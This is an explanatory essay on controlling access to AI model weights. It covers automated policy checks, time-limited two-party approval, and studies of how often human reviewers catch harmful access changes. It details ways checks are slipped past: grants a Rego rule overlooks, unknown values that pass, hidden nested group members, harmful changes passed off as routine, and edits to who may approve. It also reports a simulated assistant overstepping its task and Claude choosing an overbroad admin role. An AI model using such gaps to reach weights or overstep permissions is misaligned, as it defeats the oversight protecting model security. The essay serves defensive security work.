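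The Ministry of Justice has been more cautious with access rules. Its *Cloud Platform IAM Policy GitHub Action* describes a program that searches the text of a pull request for changes to roles and access policies and marks any it finds as failed, so that a member of the platform team has to review them. The description is undated, so the ministry's newer approval service may since have taken over some of this work. Even so, the description shows the ministry using automation to send access changes to human reviewers, while the approval service handles other changes.

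A second platform at the ministry requires human review of every change and uses programs to determine who must review it. Usually, a colleague from the author's own team can approve a change. If the plan contains a resource type on a fixed list, a script blocks the deployment until someone from the platform team approves it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *How to review MP Environments pull requests*. Changes must also pass Open Policy Agent rules, which forbid certain changes for security reasons. The Ministry of Justice's *Deploying your infrastructure* lists other security scanners as optional, and engineers may silence a finding with a comment in the code if they have a valid reason.

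DoorDash, a food delivery company, went further towards replacing reviewers. Its engineers used to wait repeatedly for the security team's review, sometimes because a change had gone out of date during an earlier wait. The company then wrote its security policies as rules and ran them on each pull request with Conftest, a tool built on Open Policy Agent. Changes that broke no rule no longer needed the security team's approval. HashiCorp's *Terraform Code Reviews*, an undated summary of a talk about the project, reports that this greatly sped up deployment, but gives no measurements and does not discuss mistakes. Its example of a delayed change concerns network rules. A mistaken network rule can be serious, but it usually leaves other barriers in place, whereas a grant on `weights-prod` gives its holder the files directly.

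### Grants and values that a rule overlooks

The weights rule blocks one way of giving `evals` access but misses others. If an engineer grants the group the same reading role on the whole project that contains `weights-prod`, Terraform lists the change as a `google_project_iam_member`. The rule checks only `google_storage_bucket_iam_member`, so `deny` stays empty and the plan passes, although every member of `evals` can then read the weights. The rule also misses the two other Terraform resource types for bucket grants, and any unlabelled bucket.

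Specialists make the same kind of mistake. The sample rule in Open Policy Agent's tutorial, which misses Google's grants, can miss Amazon's too, because it detects IAM changes by the exact resource type `aws_iam`. Amazon's access resources have longer names, such as the `aws_iam_policy` in a sample plan that a user posted in *Terraform and OPA*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum. A plan that only created such a policy would therefore receive automatic approval. The code is a teaching example, but the error is easy to overlook because the tutorial's test plans contain no IAM changes, so the rule works as expected on them.

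The remedy is to list what the program may approve instead of what it must block:

```rego
needs_review contains c.address if {
    some c in input.resource_changes
    c.change.actions != ["no-op"]
    not c.type in routine_types
}
```

Here `routine_types` lists the resource types for which the team has written rules. A project-wide grant is not on the list, so it goes to a person even though nobody foresaw it. The drawback is that people review nearly everything at first, and their workload falls only as the list grows. For each type on the list, the team still needs a rule like the one for `weights-prod`, because the type alone does not show whether a grant is dangerous.

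A subtler problem is that missing data can make a rule pass a plan it should deny. If a plan creates a new program account and gives it access to the weights in the same step, the plan may not yet have a value for `member`. Rego cannot build the denial message without that value, so it produces no message and the grant passes. The same happens if the data is in an unexpected place. HCP Terraform puts the plan under `input.plan`, so the weights rule, if copied there unchanged, would find no `resource_changes` and pass every plan.

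A plan marks unknown values in a field named `after_unknown`, so the team can add a rule that rejects any access grant whose bucket or member is still unknown. Engineers can often avoid the rejection by creating the account in one pull request and granting it access in the next.

### Tests of rules and tests of outcomes

A program applies a rule every time, even when the rule is wrong. HashiCorp publishes a sample rule meant to limit databases to 128 gigabytes, but its code rejects any size other than exactly 128. A reviewer who knew the rule's purpose would approve a 64-gigabyte database, but the program would block it.

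One test with a smaller database would have revealed the mistake. Open Policy Agent's `opa test` command runs a rule on invented inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A test suite for the weights rule would contain the two inputs shown earlier, a project-wide grant, a grant with an unknown member, and at least one real plan in the exact format the deployment system supplies.

The tests can be faulty, however. HashiCorp's sample test for another rule checks only that the set `deny` exists. In Rego, this set exists even when it is empty, so the test would pass even if the rule blocked nothing. A sound test counts the messages in the set, for instance with `count(deny) == 1`.

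Tests cover only the cases somebody has thought of, and an engineer who forgets about project-wide grants when writing the rule will probably forget them when writing the tests. But after an incident, the team can add the change that caused it as a test, and any later edit that reintroduces the fault will fail that test. Human reviewers learn from incidents too, but they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

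Checks on outcomes examine whether the system still has the properties it should have, so they depend less on foresight than checks that look for particular lines in a plan. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it runs such tests "where appropriate" on new infrastructure code. The company calls these properties security invariants, meaning conditions that must hold no matter what else changes. In its example, two machines must not be able to send network traffic to each other, and a test checks that they can't, regardless of which of many possible settings would have opened the connection.

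Anthropic's example concerns networks, and the company did not say whether it tests access to weights in the same way. A comparable test for `weights-prod` would use an account outside every approved group, try to read a dummy file in the bucket, and pass only if the storage service refused. It would catch a grant to `allUsers` or to all staff, whether somebody made it on the bucket, the project or a container above the project. It would not catch the project-wide grant to `evals` unless the test account belonged to `evals`, so the developer would need a test account for each group it wants to keep out. If the test runs on the live system, the grant has already taken effect when the test fails. Running it on a copy of the system gives earlier warning, but only if the copy has the same groups and grants.

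An automated check cannot determine whether twelve evaluators need access to the production weights. Supporters of automation accept this and leave such questions to people, so their case depends on how many access changes are routine. If a company creates a new project every day with the same five roles, a rule can cover nearly all of the grants. But if each grant of access to the weights is a special case, the approved list will change as often as the grants do, and people will have as much to review as before.

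Automated rules work best where no judgment is needed. Anthropic uses its cloud provider's policy enforcement to stop anyone from writing model weights to storage outside its security perimeter, but it requires a second employee to approve requests to access the weights.

Automated checks can also enforce human review. In July 2026, the engineers behind GOV.UK, the British government's website, decided to use Gatekeeper, which applies Open Policy Agent's rules to changes in Kubernetes. They were building a system in which one person requests a job and another approves it, and *Use OPA Gatekeeper* (2026) explains that they wanted to stop a malicious user from doing both. Gatekeeper rejects an approval from the person who made the request, while the second person still judges what the job would do.

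## The case for keeping individual grants outside the repository

The GOV.UK engineers planned to put one rule into code, that nobody may approve their own request, and to handle requests and approvals in a running system. A third view of access control is that developers should do the same for every sensitive resource. For `weights-prod`, for example, code should define who may receive access, for how long and with whose approval, and a live service should issue each grant under those rules.

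Supporters of this view point out that access needs change quickly. An evaluator may need the production weights for one afternoon to repeat a test that gave a strange result. If grants are kept in a repository, giving and then removing that access takes two pull requests. If each of the twelve members of `evals` needs the weights once a month, that makes 288 pull requests a year for one group and one bucket. It is much easier to ask once for a permanent grant to the whole group, as the engineer in the running example did.

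A permanent grant lasts until somebody removes it, and nobody has much reason to. Evaluators lose nothing by keeping access they no longer use, while a colleague who deletes the grant from the access file might break someone's work. An engineer can solve the problem of forgotten grants by adding an end date to the file, but a request for one afternoon of access would still have to go through a pull request, a plan and a deployment.

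### A four-hour request for `weights-prod`

Suppose the developer replaces the permanent `evals` line with an approval rule. The format below is invented, but a real rule would need similar fields:

```yaml
resource: weights-prod
role: roles/storage.objectViewer
may_request: group:evals@example.com
approvers: group:weights-owners@example.com
approvals_needed: 1
requester_may_approve: false
longest_grant: 4h
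```

This rule does not itself give anyone access. At 14:00, Ana, an engineer in `evals`, asks the access service for the reading role on the bucket. She writes that a safety test failed on the production model but passed on a copy. The service confirms her identity and that she belongs to `evals`, looks up the rule for `weights-prod`, and sends her request to the owners of the weights. One of them asks whether a smaller model would do, learns that the test needs the exact production files, and approves the request at 14:10.

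The service then uses its own non-human account to add a grant for Ana alone. Its database records her reason, the approver and the end time. At 18:10 the service removes the grant, and if Ana needs more time she has to ask again.

The removal will fail if the service is down at 18:10. It is safer to write the end time into the grant, using Google Cloud's time-based conditions, so that Ana's access ends even if nothing deletes the grant. The access files also have to allow for temporary grants, or the next deployment may remove Ana's during her test, as it would remove an undeclared emergency grant.

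Under the permanent group grant, an attacker who takes over any evaluator's account can read the weights at any time. If each evaluator instead holds one four-hour grant a month, each account has access for 48 hours a year, or about 0.5% of the time. Outside those hours, the attacker has to submit a request and deceive an owner into approving it. New members of `evals` would also have to request access, whereas the permanent grant would let them read the weights from their first day.

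The 0.5% figure overstates the protection, because an attacker who controls Ana's account can wait for her next grant. Four hours may also be enough to copy the weights over a fast connection. A developer with expiring grants therefore still needs limits on outgoing data.

The service also creates more decisions. The owners approved the permanent grant once, but they would now receive 144 requests a year from this group. Nearly all would be legitimate, so the owners might start approving them without reading them. Each request is easier to judge than the original pull request, though, because it concerns one person with a stated reason on a particular afternoon.

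### AccessManager and Anthropic's two-party control

OpenAI's AccessManager worked on this principle in June 2024. Each resource had its own policy for who could approve a request, which OpenAI could make strict or flexible. Access to storage that held model weights always required approval from several people. Grants on sensitive resources expired after a set period unless somebody renewed them.

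The newest public description of AccessManager is in OpenAI's undated job advertisement for a manager of its identity platform. OpenAI wants the manager to extend the service to the "human and agent lifecycles", so that it covers AI agents as well as staff. It also wants routine access to become automatic and sensitive access to have time limits. The manager would build an "access graph" and a catalogue of resources, so that staff can explain access decisions using a resource's owner, its sensitivity and how people use it. The advertisement does not show how much of this OpenAI has built.

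Anthropic described a similar system in May 2025 under the name "two-party control". An employee who needs access to model weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically, although Anthropic did not publish the time limit. With a reviewed access file, by contrast, the second person may have approved the access months before anyone uses it.

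In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that a second employee also had to approve requests for "other sensitive resources". A separate control requires privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour, which limits how long a stolen login works but does not end the underlying grant. Anthropic described both controls again in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. In July, it added on its Transparency Hub that it validates access separately for each user.

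Two-party approval was still among the ten listed controls in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party approval has exceptions.

Anthropic claims less for this control than its name might suggest. Its weight security is not designed to stop a "sophisticated insider", which it defines as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request time-limited access to them. Ana would count as one because she can submit a request. A second approver makes theft harder for her, but the main benefit Anthropic claims is that one compromised account is less likely to expose the weights.

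Temporary grants may not have entirely replaced permanent ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, Anthropic said it had reduced the number of human and program accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. This was part of a security effort that began in April, partly because Anthropic's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling access. Anthropic gave no numbers, and some accounts may still have this access.

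Some accounts probably need standing access to the model weights. A program that serves a model to customers, for example, may need to load the weights at any hour and cannot wait for an approver. Grants to such programs are few and seldom change, so a reviewed access file works well for them. The case for managing grants in a live service is strongest for people, who need the weights only intermittently.

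### Rules and the data they read

The third view depends on a distinction between policy and data. A policy is a rule, such as "members of `evals` may request four hours of access". The data is the facts a program applies the rule to, including who belongs to `evals` and who currently holds a grant. Supporters want people to review the policy and let the service change the data.

Google built its own authorisation system around this distinction. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe how it decides who may open a file in Drive or a private video on YouTube. The system stores each grant as a "relation tuple", a short statement that connects an object, a relation and a user. In the paper's notation, the permanent grant from the running example would need tuples like these:

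```
group:evals#member@27
bucket:weights-prod#reader@group:evals#member
```

The first tuple makes user 27 a member of `evals`, and the second makes every member of `evals` a reader of `weights-prod`. When user 27 tries to read the weights, Zanzibar follows the chain from the bucket to the group to the user. The chain can be much longer if groups contain other groups.

The rules are in a separate "namespace configuration". One rule might make every editor of a document a viewer too, and another might let anyone who can view a folder view the documents inside it. Each rule applies to all documents, so nobody has to store an extra tuple for every file. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* calls the two parts a schema and a tuple store. There is good reason to review schema changes most carefully, because an error in the schema can expose every object of a type, whereas an error in one tuple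 usually exposes a single object or group.

Zanzibar, Google's authorization system, held more than two trillion access entries in 2019, far too many for people to review. It shows that rules and grants can be kept separate at enormous scale. But Google's services let billions of users share their own files and photos, while an AI developer might have only a handful of buckets with production weights, so Zanzibar doesn't show that access to weights changes too often for pull requests.

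Separating data from rules also creates a timing problem, which Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose an administrator removes Ben from `evals` at 14:00, and a colleague uploads a new model to the bucket at 14:05. If a server checks Ben's next request against a copy of the data from 13:59, he can read weights that arrived after he lost access. Zanzibar prevents this by giving the application a token that encodes a time. The application stores the token with the new content and sends it with later checks, and Zanzibar then uses data at least as recent as the token.

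An access service for model weights needs a similar guarantee, or a person may still have access after their grant is removed. It also needs its own way to make grants expire, because the paper's tuple notation has no field for an end time.

### New routes to the weights

Critics point out that moving grants out of the repository makes the approval rules more dangerous. Consider this edit to the rule for `weights-prod`:

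```diff
-approvers: group:weights-owners@example.com
+approvers: group:evals@example.com
```

An edit to the approval rules could let evaluators approve one another's requests without the owners of the weights taking part. The edit creates no grant, so a security team that watches only for new grants would see nothing until the first request. If an administrator can make this change on a settings page, one person can weaken every later approval without review.

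The service's account is another target, because it can set permissions on every bucket the service manages. If a pipeline identity still has the same power, the developer has to protect two such accounts. The developer can remove the pipeline's right to set permissions on `weights-prod`, but then the pipeline can no longer manage the permanent grants to programs on that bucket.

If the service creates a grant whenever a request is marked as approved, an administrator of its database can add a false request and mark it as approved. The administrator might not need access to the requester's or approver's account. A developer can prevent this by requiring each approver to sign the decision with a security key and having the service verify the signature before it creates the grant. Someone who can change the service's code could still remove that check, so the code needs the same review as other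 sensitive infrastructure.

Outages are a further risk. Google designed Zanzibar for high availability because applications have to deny users access when they cannot check permissions. Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, which means under about five minutes of downtime a year. A small internal service is unlikely to match that, and each outage would push staff towards using break-glass accounts.

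The last objection is that a reviewer of the repository can no longer see who has access. The permanent `evals` line showed that the group could read the weights, whereas the approval rule shows only who may request access. This loss is smaller than it seems, because neither the access file nor the Terraform plan listed the group's twelve members. A live service can show more fully who has access. Zanzibar's Expand function, for example, applies the rules and returns the users and groups with access to an object. Systems of this kind can also list the resources a particular person can reach.

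### Reviewed rules and a log of every grant

Supporters can answer most of these objections by keeping the approval rules in access files. The edit that let evaluators approve one another would then appear in a pull request, where an owner of the weights could reject it. Such changes should be much rarer than requests for access, so reviewers can spend longer on each one.

The service also has to log every grant. For Ana's request, a useful entry would contain her name, the role, the bucket, her reason, the approver, the start and end times, and the version of the rule that applied. An investigator could then find who approved the access and the pull request that made that person an approver.

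The log also restores a way to detect unauthorised grants. When only the pipeline could set permissions, a change by any other account was suspicious. With a live service, a program can compare each permission change in Google Cloud's log with the approved requests, and the security team can investigate any change without a match. The record of requests must be stored where the service's administrators cannot edit it, or an intruder with their access could add a matching entry.

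It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic combines a live service with reviewed rules in this way. OpenAI has not disclosed whether staff change AccessManager's policies through pull requests. Its May 2026 framework lists detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights, but OpenAI says only that provisioning of access to model parameters through software interfaces "may be monitored and logged". In 2025, Anthropic presented two-party control and code review as separate measures and did not say whether code review covers the rules about who can act as the second party. It also described centralised security logs and monitoring of access to weights, but did not say whether they include every grant.

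## Which bad access changes review catches

Reviewing individual access grants and reviewing the rules behind them both depend on a person to read each proposed change and reject harmful ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its reviewers catch harmful access changes, so any estimate has to come from experiments on similar tasks. In those experiments, people caught between 3% and about 70% of the problems. Much of the difference came from how visible the problem was and whether people were looking for it.

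### Errors visible in the text

Some harmful changes are visible in the diff itself. Suppose an engineer edits the access file for `weights-prod` like this:

```diff
-    "group:training@example.com",
+    "group:training-all@example.com",
...
-  role   = "roles/storage.objectViewer"
+  role   = "roles/storage.admin"
```

A reviewer who knows the company's groups can see that the first edit names the wrong one, and a reviewer who knows Google's roles can see that the second grants a role that lets its holders delete the weights and change who may read them. A grant to `allUsers` is even easier to spot. But a reviewer could still miss the wrong group name, because `training-all` differs from the right one by only four characters.

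A missing end date is harder to notice than a visible error because the reviewer has to remember that temporary access should expire and see that the engineer left out the expiry condition. An automated check can require an end date on every grant to a person, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the date is reasonable.

### Fifty-two readers instead of twelve

Other changes look harmless unless the reviewer knows something that isn't in the diff. Suppose `evals` has 12 direct members and also contains a second group, `vendor-redteam`, of 40 contractors hired to attack models to find their weaknesses. Google Cloud applies a group's grants to the members of any group inside it, so the one-line change that adds `evals` to the access file gives 52 people access to the production weights.

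Neither the diff nor the plan reveals this. A careful reviewer who asks whether the evaluators need the weights may get an honest and convincing answer about the 12 colleagues that both people have in mind. To notice the contractors, the reviewer would need something like this next to the diff:

```
group:evals@example.com
  gains roles/storage.objectViewer on weights-prod

Direct members                     12
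Members through vendor-redteam     40
People who gain read access        52
  employees                        12
  contractors                      40
```

A program can produce this summary by looking up `evals` in the company's directory, following every group inside it until only people remain, and removing duplicates and anyone who can already read the bucket. The build server therefore needs permission to read the directory as well as the Terraform plan. The list is correct only at the moment the program makes it.

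Access-control researchers are familiar with the danger of hidden memberships. *SoK* (2023), a survey of work on writing access policies, describes an administrator who cannot see that a user is joining a group with conflicting permissions and may accidentally give that user access to financial records.

Inherited roles create the same difficulty. The diff for a project-wide grant might not mention `weights-prod`, so the reviewer has to know what the project contains, including buckets that other teams created.

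A deleted restriction can be harder to judge than a new grant. Suppose a deny policy stops contractors from reading any weights, and an engineer removes it in a pull request titled "Delete unused policies". The change adds no principal or role, so the sample Rego rule for `weights-prod`, which examines only newly created grants, would pass it. But if `evals` already has its grant, the 40 contractors gain access as soon as the deny policy is deleted.

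An edit that seems to lengthen a prohibition can loosen it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) gives the example of a musician with songs in Amazon's cloud storage. The musician's first policy has an "Allow" statement that lets everyone read every file and a "Deny" statement that blocks everyone from every file, so nobody can read anything. The musician then changes the "Deny" statement to cover everything except two listed sets of files, which makes those files public even though the "Allow" statement hasn't changed.

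### Harmful changes presented as routine

A dishonest engineer, or an attacker with an engineer's account, can choose the kind of change a reviewer is least likely to question. The `evals` line would be a good choice because its author could truthfully describe it in the pull request as access for pre-release testing, without mentioning the contractors.

The author also controls the size and timing of the change. A pull request that renames groups across forty buckets could include one bucket where the new name belongs to a different group. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on a dataset of security-related review comments, cites warnings from research on Google's Chromium OS about tired reviewers and changes that mix several purposes. An attacker can also spread the harm over many small pull requests, each of which a reasonable reviewer would approve.

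Bad actions are harder to catch when they look plausible, as an experiment with an AI assistant shows. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of these seven on average.

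The average combines very different results for different actions. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People mostly stopped the action that looked risky and allowed the one that looked helpful. Yan's participants were not reviewing code, and a call to an airport does little harm, so the percentages do not apply to access changes. But an attacker who wants access to model weights has a strong reason to make the request look helpful, as the airport call did.

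### Experiments on code review

In 2013, researchers tested security review by hiring 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws of three common types. No developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. A company therefore cannot assume that a senior engineer will catch what a junior one misses.

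Eight years later, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested how much a flaw's familiarity helps reviewers detect it. They asked 146 participants, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines in a browser. The researchers did not mention security. Each participant received one of two versions of the program, both of which failed to check what a user had typed.

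In one version, the failure allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the user types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. Of the 80 people who reviewed that version, 52 (65%) found the flaw. In the other version, the program accepted a negative number that gave the user an unfair benefit. That flaw has the same cause but isn't associated with a well-known attack, and only 14 of 66 reviewers (21%) found it.

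The team then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Twenty more people found it, but the remaining 60, or 41% of all participants, still did not.

A grant to `allUsers` resembles the SQL injection, because most engineers who work with cloud storage have heard of files exposed this way. The nested contractors are closer to the negative number, since they carry no well-known warning sign. They are probably harder to find than the negative number, because the diff for `evals` leaves out information a reviewer needs, while Braz and colleagues made sure the code on screen contained all of it.

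A follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested how instructions affect code review. The researchers gave 150 participants a 160-line change that let users register for a website. Its two flaws were that it wrote sensitive account details to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers asked one group simply to review the code and told the others to look for security problems. Some of the others also received a checklist.

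| Instructions | Participants | Found the data in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |

The checklists did not significantly improve on the bare instruction. One had 22 items, and the other had seven chosen to suit this change, including the two flaws. Several people who had received no security instruction said afterwards that they had concentrated on other qualities of the code, such as its structure.

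People who review access files know that access is a security matter, so they may perform more like the participants who received the instruction. But an engineer who reviews Terraform all week may check mainly whether the code will run. The results suggest that explicitly asking the reviewer of any change to `weights-prod` who could misuse it would be an easy precaution, and that a long checklist would add little.

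In both experiments, volunteers reviewed unfamiliar code alone, with nothing at stake. An owner of the weights knows the system and can question the author, which should help. But every participant received a change with a planted flaw, whereas a real reviewer may approve hundreds of harmless changes before seeing a harmful one. Nobody has shown which difference matters more.

Records of ordinary code review suggest that reviewers pay little attention to security. *SeRe* cites a study in which only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, addressed security. Most changes may have had no security problem to discuss, so this figure doesn't show how often review catches one. *SeRe* also cites an analysis of 3,126 open-source projects. Those with more thorough review had fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference. For access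 files, that is a reason to give one owner better information before adding another approver. But the analysis found only a correlation, and careful projects may have fewer vulnerabilities for other reasons.

### How well people read access policies

The closest evidence on access rules comes from Vatsa and colleagues, who asked 41 graduate students and software engineers to examine policies written for Amazon's cloud. The participants rated their experience with Amazon's access system at about three out of five.

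In the first task, several statements in a policy granted narrow access, but one broad statement with a wildcard opened every storage bucket in the account. The researchers asked participants to list everything the policy allowed, and only 25 of 41 (61%) gave the full scope. When asked to name one file that people could reach outside the reports bucket, 29 answered correctly and 12 could not.

In the second task, participants compared an old policy with a new one and listed what had changed. The two policies looked different but allowed the same requests. Eighteen people correctly answered that no access had been added, and 16 that none had been removed. This task measured false alarms, so it does not show how many harmful edits the participants would have missed. False alarms still matter, because a reviewer who keeps questioning harmless rewrites wastes time and may lose colleagues' patience.

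Participants then repeated both tasks with a tool that computes which files a policy opens and shows a short summary. All 41 now gave the full scope of the first policy. In the comparison, correct answers rose to 39 for added access and 38 for removed access. Everyone had already seen the policies before using the tool, but the researchers estimated how much this practice could have helped and concluded that it was unlikely to explain most of the gain.

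These results apply to access review better than those on web applications do, because the participants read real access rules. They support showing reviewers a computed summary, such as the list of 52 people. The version of the tool in the study would not have produced that list, because it summarised files and not group members. The study also made one part of review easier by asking participants directly how far the access reached. A reviewer of the `evals` line would have to think of that question first.

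### Errors in infrastructure repositories

Studies of real repositories show which mistakes engineers make, but not how many of those mistakes reviewers caught. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, examined the history of 541 repositories, 94 of them belonging to the e-commerce company VTEX and the Brazilian bank Nubank. A program classified commits by words such as "fix" and "bug" in their messages and by patterns in the changed code.

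Between 16% and 18% of commits to infrastructure code involved at least one defect, depending on where the repositories came from. Wrong settings were the most common kind. Of these, 30% to 43% concerned credentials, a category that includes passwords, tokens, users, roles and IAM policies. The program classified only 0.4% to 0.6% of commits as involving security defects.

The low figure for security is hard to interpret, because the method finds only mistakes that somebody noticed and described. An engineer who cannot work because a grant is too narrow complains the same day, but nobody has a reason to report a grant that is too broad, since everything works. Developers at the two companies credited their internal quality controls for the small number of security defects. They may be right, but the number would also be small if errors went undetected.

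Other evidence suggests that excessive permissions are common. *TerraProbe* (2026), which tests repairs that AI models make to Terraform code, cites a survey in which 84.5% of the Terraform repositories examined had a pattern called "admin by default". Any engineers who reviewed those files let the pattern through, but the figure does not show how many repositories required review or how many of the permissions exposed anything valuable.

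The largest recent dataset cannot provide a detection rate either. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) draws on 349,156 pull requests to infrastructure code from January 2025 to May 2026. Project maintainers merged 78.9% of those written by people. The rest were not necessarily bad changes that review caught, because authors also abandon pull requests, replace them or submit duplicates. The paper's categories for unmerged pull requests do not separate out security objections.

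Barrak and colleagues also labelled changes that broadened permissions, based on the effective access they granted. An AI model assigned the labels from the title, the description, the diff and the names of the other changed files. From these it could detect that the `evals` line grants access, but it could not count the contractors. Researchers who study review from public repositories therefore face the same limit as a reviewer who sees only the diff.

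### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

In 2026, Anthropic measured how often people stop a harmful request among Claude Code's routine permission prompts. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect. The vendor recorded that 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command and the rest approved it. Anthropic's classifier, a model that judges each command automatically, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

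People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of those commands are probably safe.

Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing these prompts with the classifier as the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant prompts tire people out, but noted that the classifier missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader claims about its safety.

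The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often an owner of the weights would reject a bad grant, because approving an agent's command differs from reviewing a pull request. Agent users approve commands in the middle of their own work, often dozens of times in a session, and they want the task to continue. Pull request reviewers read someone else's change with a description, can take an hour over it and ask questions, and their names stay on the record.

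Another of Anthropic's figures fits this difference. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. People seem to engage more with larger proposals that they see less often, although many may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

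The decline over a session is the more useful finding for access review. Owners of `weights-prod` who receive a few requests a week are in a better position than the testers, but an owner who has to approve fifty small grants in an afternoon is working in conditions that begin to resemble those of the experiment.

Anthropic also described a case in which one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. A human reviewer could also have caught the error by comparing the request with the role. Anthropic did not report how many similar errors the classifier missed, so this case does not establish a detection rate.

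### When the reviewer and the check miss the same change

Most developers would combine a reviewer with an automated check, and the value of the combination depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In an invented example, engineers propose five harmful access changes a year, the reviewer catches 60% of them, and the check catches 80%. Alone, the reviewer would miss two and the check would miss one.

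If their errors are independent, the reviewer catches 60% of whatever the check misses, and the number that gets past both is

5 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 a year,

or one every two and a half years. If the reviewer also misses every change that the check misses, one harmful change a year gets through, and the reviewer adds nothing to the check.

The automated rule and the human reviewer are likely to miss some of the same bad changes. If `evals` is on the approved list, the rule passes the new grant and the reviewer sees a familiar group name beside a green tick, but neither has checked who is in the group. The sample Rego rule also misses project-wide grants, but an attentive reviewer may notice the word "project".

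Anthropic's test is a rare measurement of this overlap. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16, or 13.6%. The testers were therefore less than half as likely to catch a command the classifier had missed as to catch a dangerous command in general. Six is a small number, and an access check works differently from this classifier, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason not to multiply two miss rates as though they were independent.

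A check can also change how people behave. Some of Yan's participants first set rules that allowed certain kinds of action, forbade others, or required the assistant to ask. They later approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who set no rules and reviewed every action one by one. The rules determined which actions each person saw, so the groups are not fully comparable. But if reviewers relax because a system has already filtered the changes, the 60% in the calculation would fall once the check was in place.

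Adding more checks of the same kind can also produce many irrelevant warnings. In one study cited by *SeRe*, combining several tools that scan code for flaws found more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant. It may help more to give the reviewer and the check different information, such as the purpose of the request for the reviewer and the full membership of every group for the check.

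### Planting bad changes to measure review

A developer could replace these borrowed estimates with its own by planting harmful changes in its review queue. The security team would write pull requests that contain an overly broad role, a group with hidden members, a deleted restriction or a misleading description, and submit them from ordinary engineers' accounts. Reviewers would know that such tests happen but not which pull requests are tests. The merge system would block every planted change, even after approval, so that no test could expose real weights.

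The team would then count how many planted changes the reviewers rejected, how many the automated checks blocked, and how many got past both. It should report each kind of change separately, because an overall score can hide which kinds reviewers miss. A reviewer who catches every grant to `allUsers` but no nested groups would score 50% on an even mix of the two.

The test needs many planted changes to measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. A company that makes few changes to `weights-prod` could not plant a hundred in a month without making the tests obvious, so it would have to include less sensitive buckets or spread the tests over a year or more.

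Reviewers who know about the tests would probably be more alert, as were reviewers told to look for security problems in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. The measured rate would then apply only while the tests continue, which is a good reason to continue them. Detailed results could show an attacker which changes get through, but a developer could fix the worst gaps first and then publish rates for broad classes of change, with the number of cases behind each.

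## Who may change the rules of review

Planting bad changes tests how well reviewers judge the changes they see. The review rules determine which changes they see, and someone can edit those rules too. In the running example, an engineer who adds `evals` to the access file needs approval from one owner of the weights, but the administrator who could delete that requirement usually doesn't need anyone's approval.

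In *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (2025), Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues trace the problem to how companies use Git. Git has no rules about who may write to which part of a repository, so companies rely on a "forge", a hosting service such as GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket that adds permissions, review and an activity log. Anyone allowed to change a forge's security rules can change them alone, so an attacker needs only one such account.

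### From the access file to the login system

Suppose the developer hosts its access files on GitHub and keeps its check files in the same repository. Someone has to guard the access files, and then someone has to guard whatever guards them. For the grant on `weights-prod`, the chain looks like this:

| Object | Who can change it | Approval needed | Record of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access file listing the readers of `weights-prod` | Engineers with write access | One owner of the weights, other than the author | Repository history |
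| Check file with the approved list | Engineers with write access | One member of the security team | Repository history |
| Ownership file, which assigns reviewers to folders | Engineers with write access | One member of the security team | Repository history |
| Membership of the reviewing teams | Team maintainers and organisation owners | None | GitHub's audit log |
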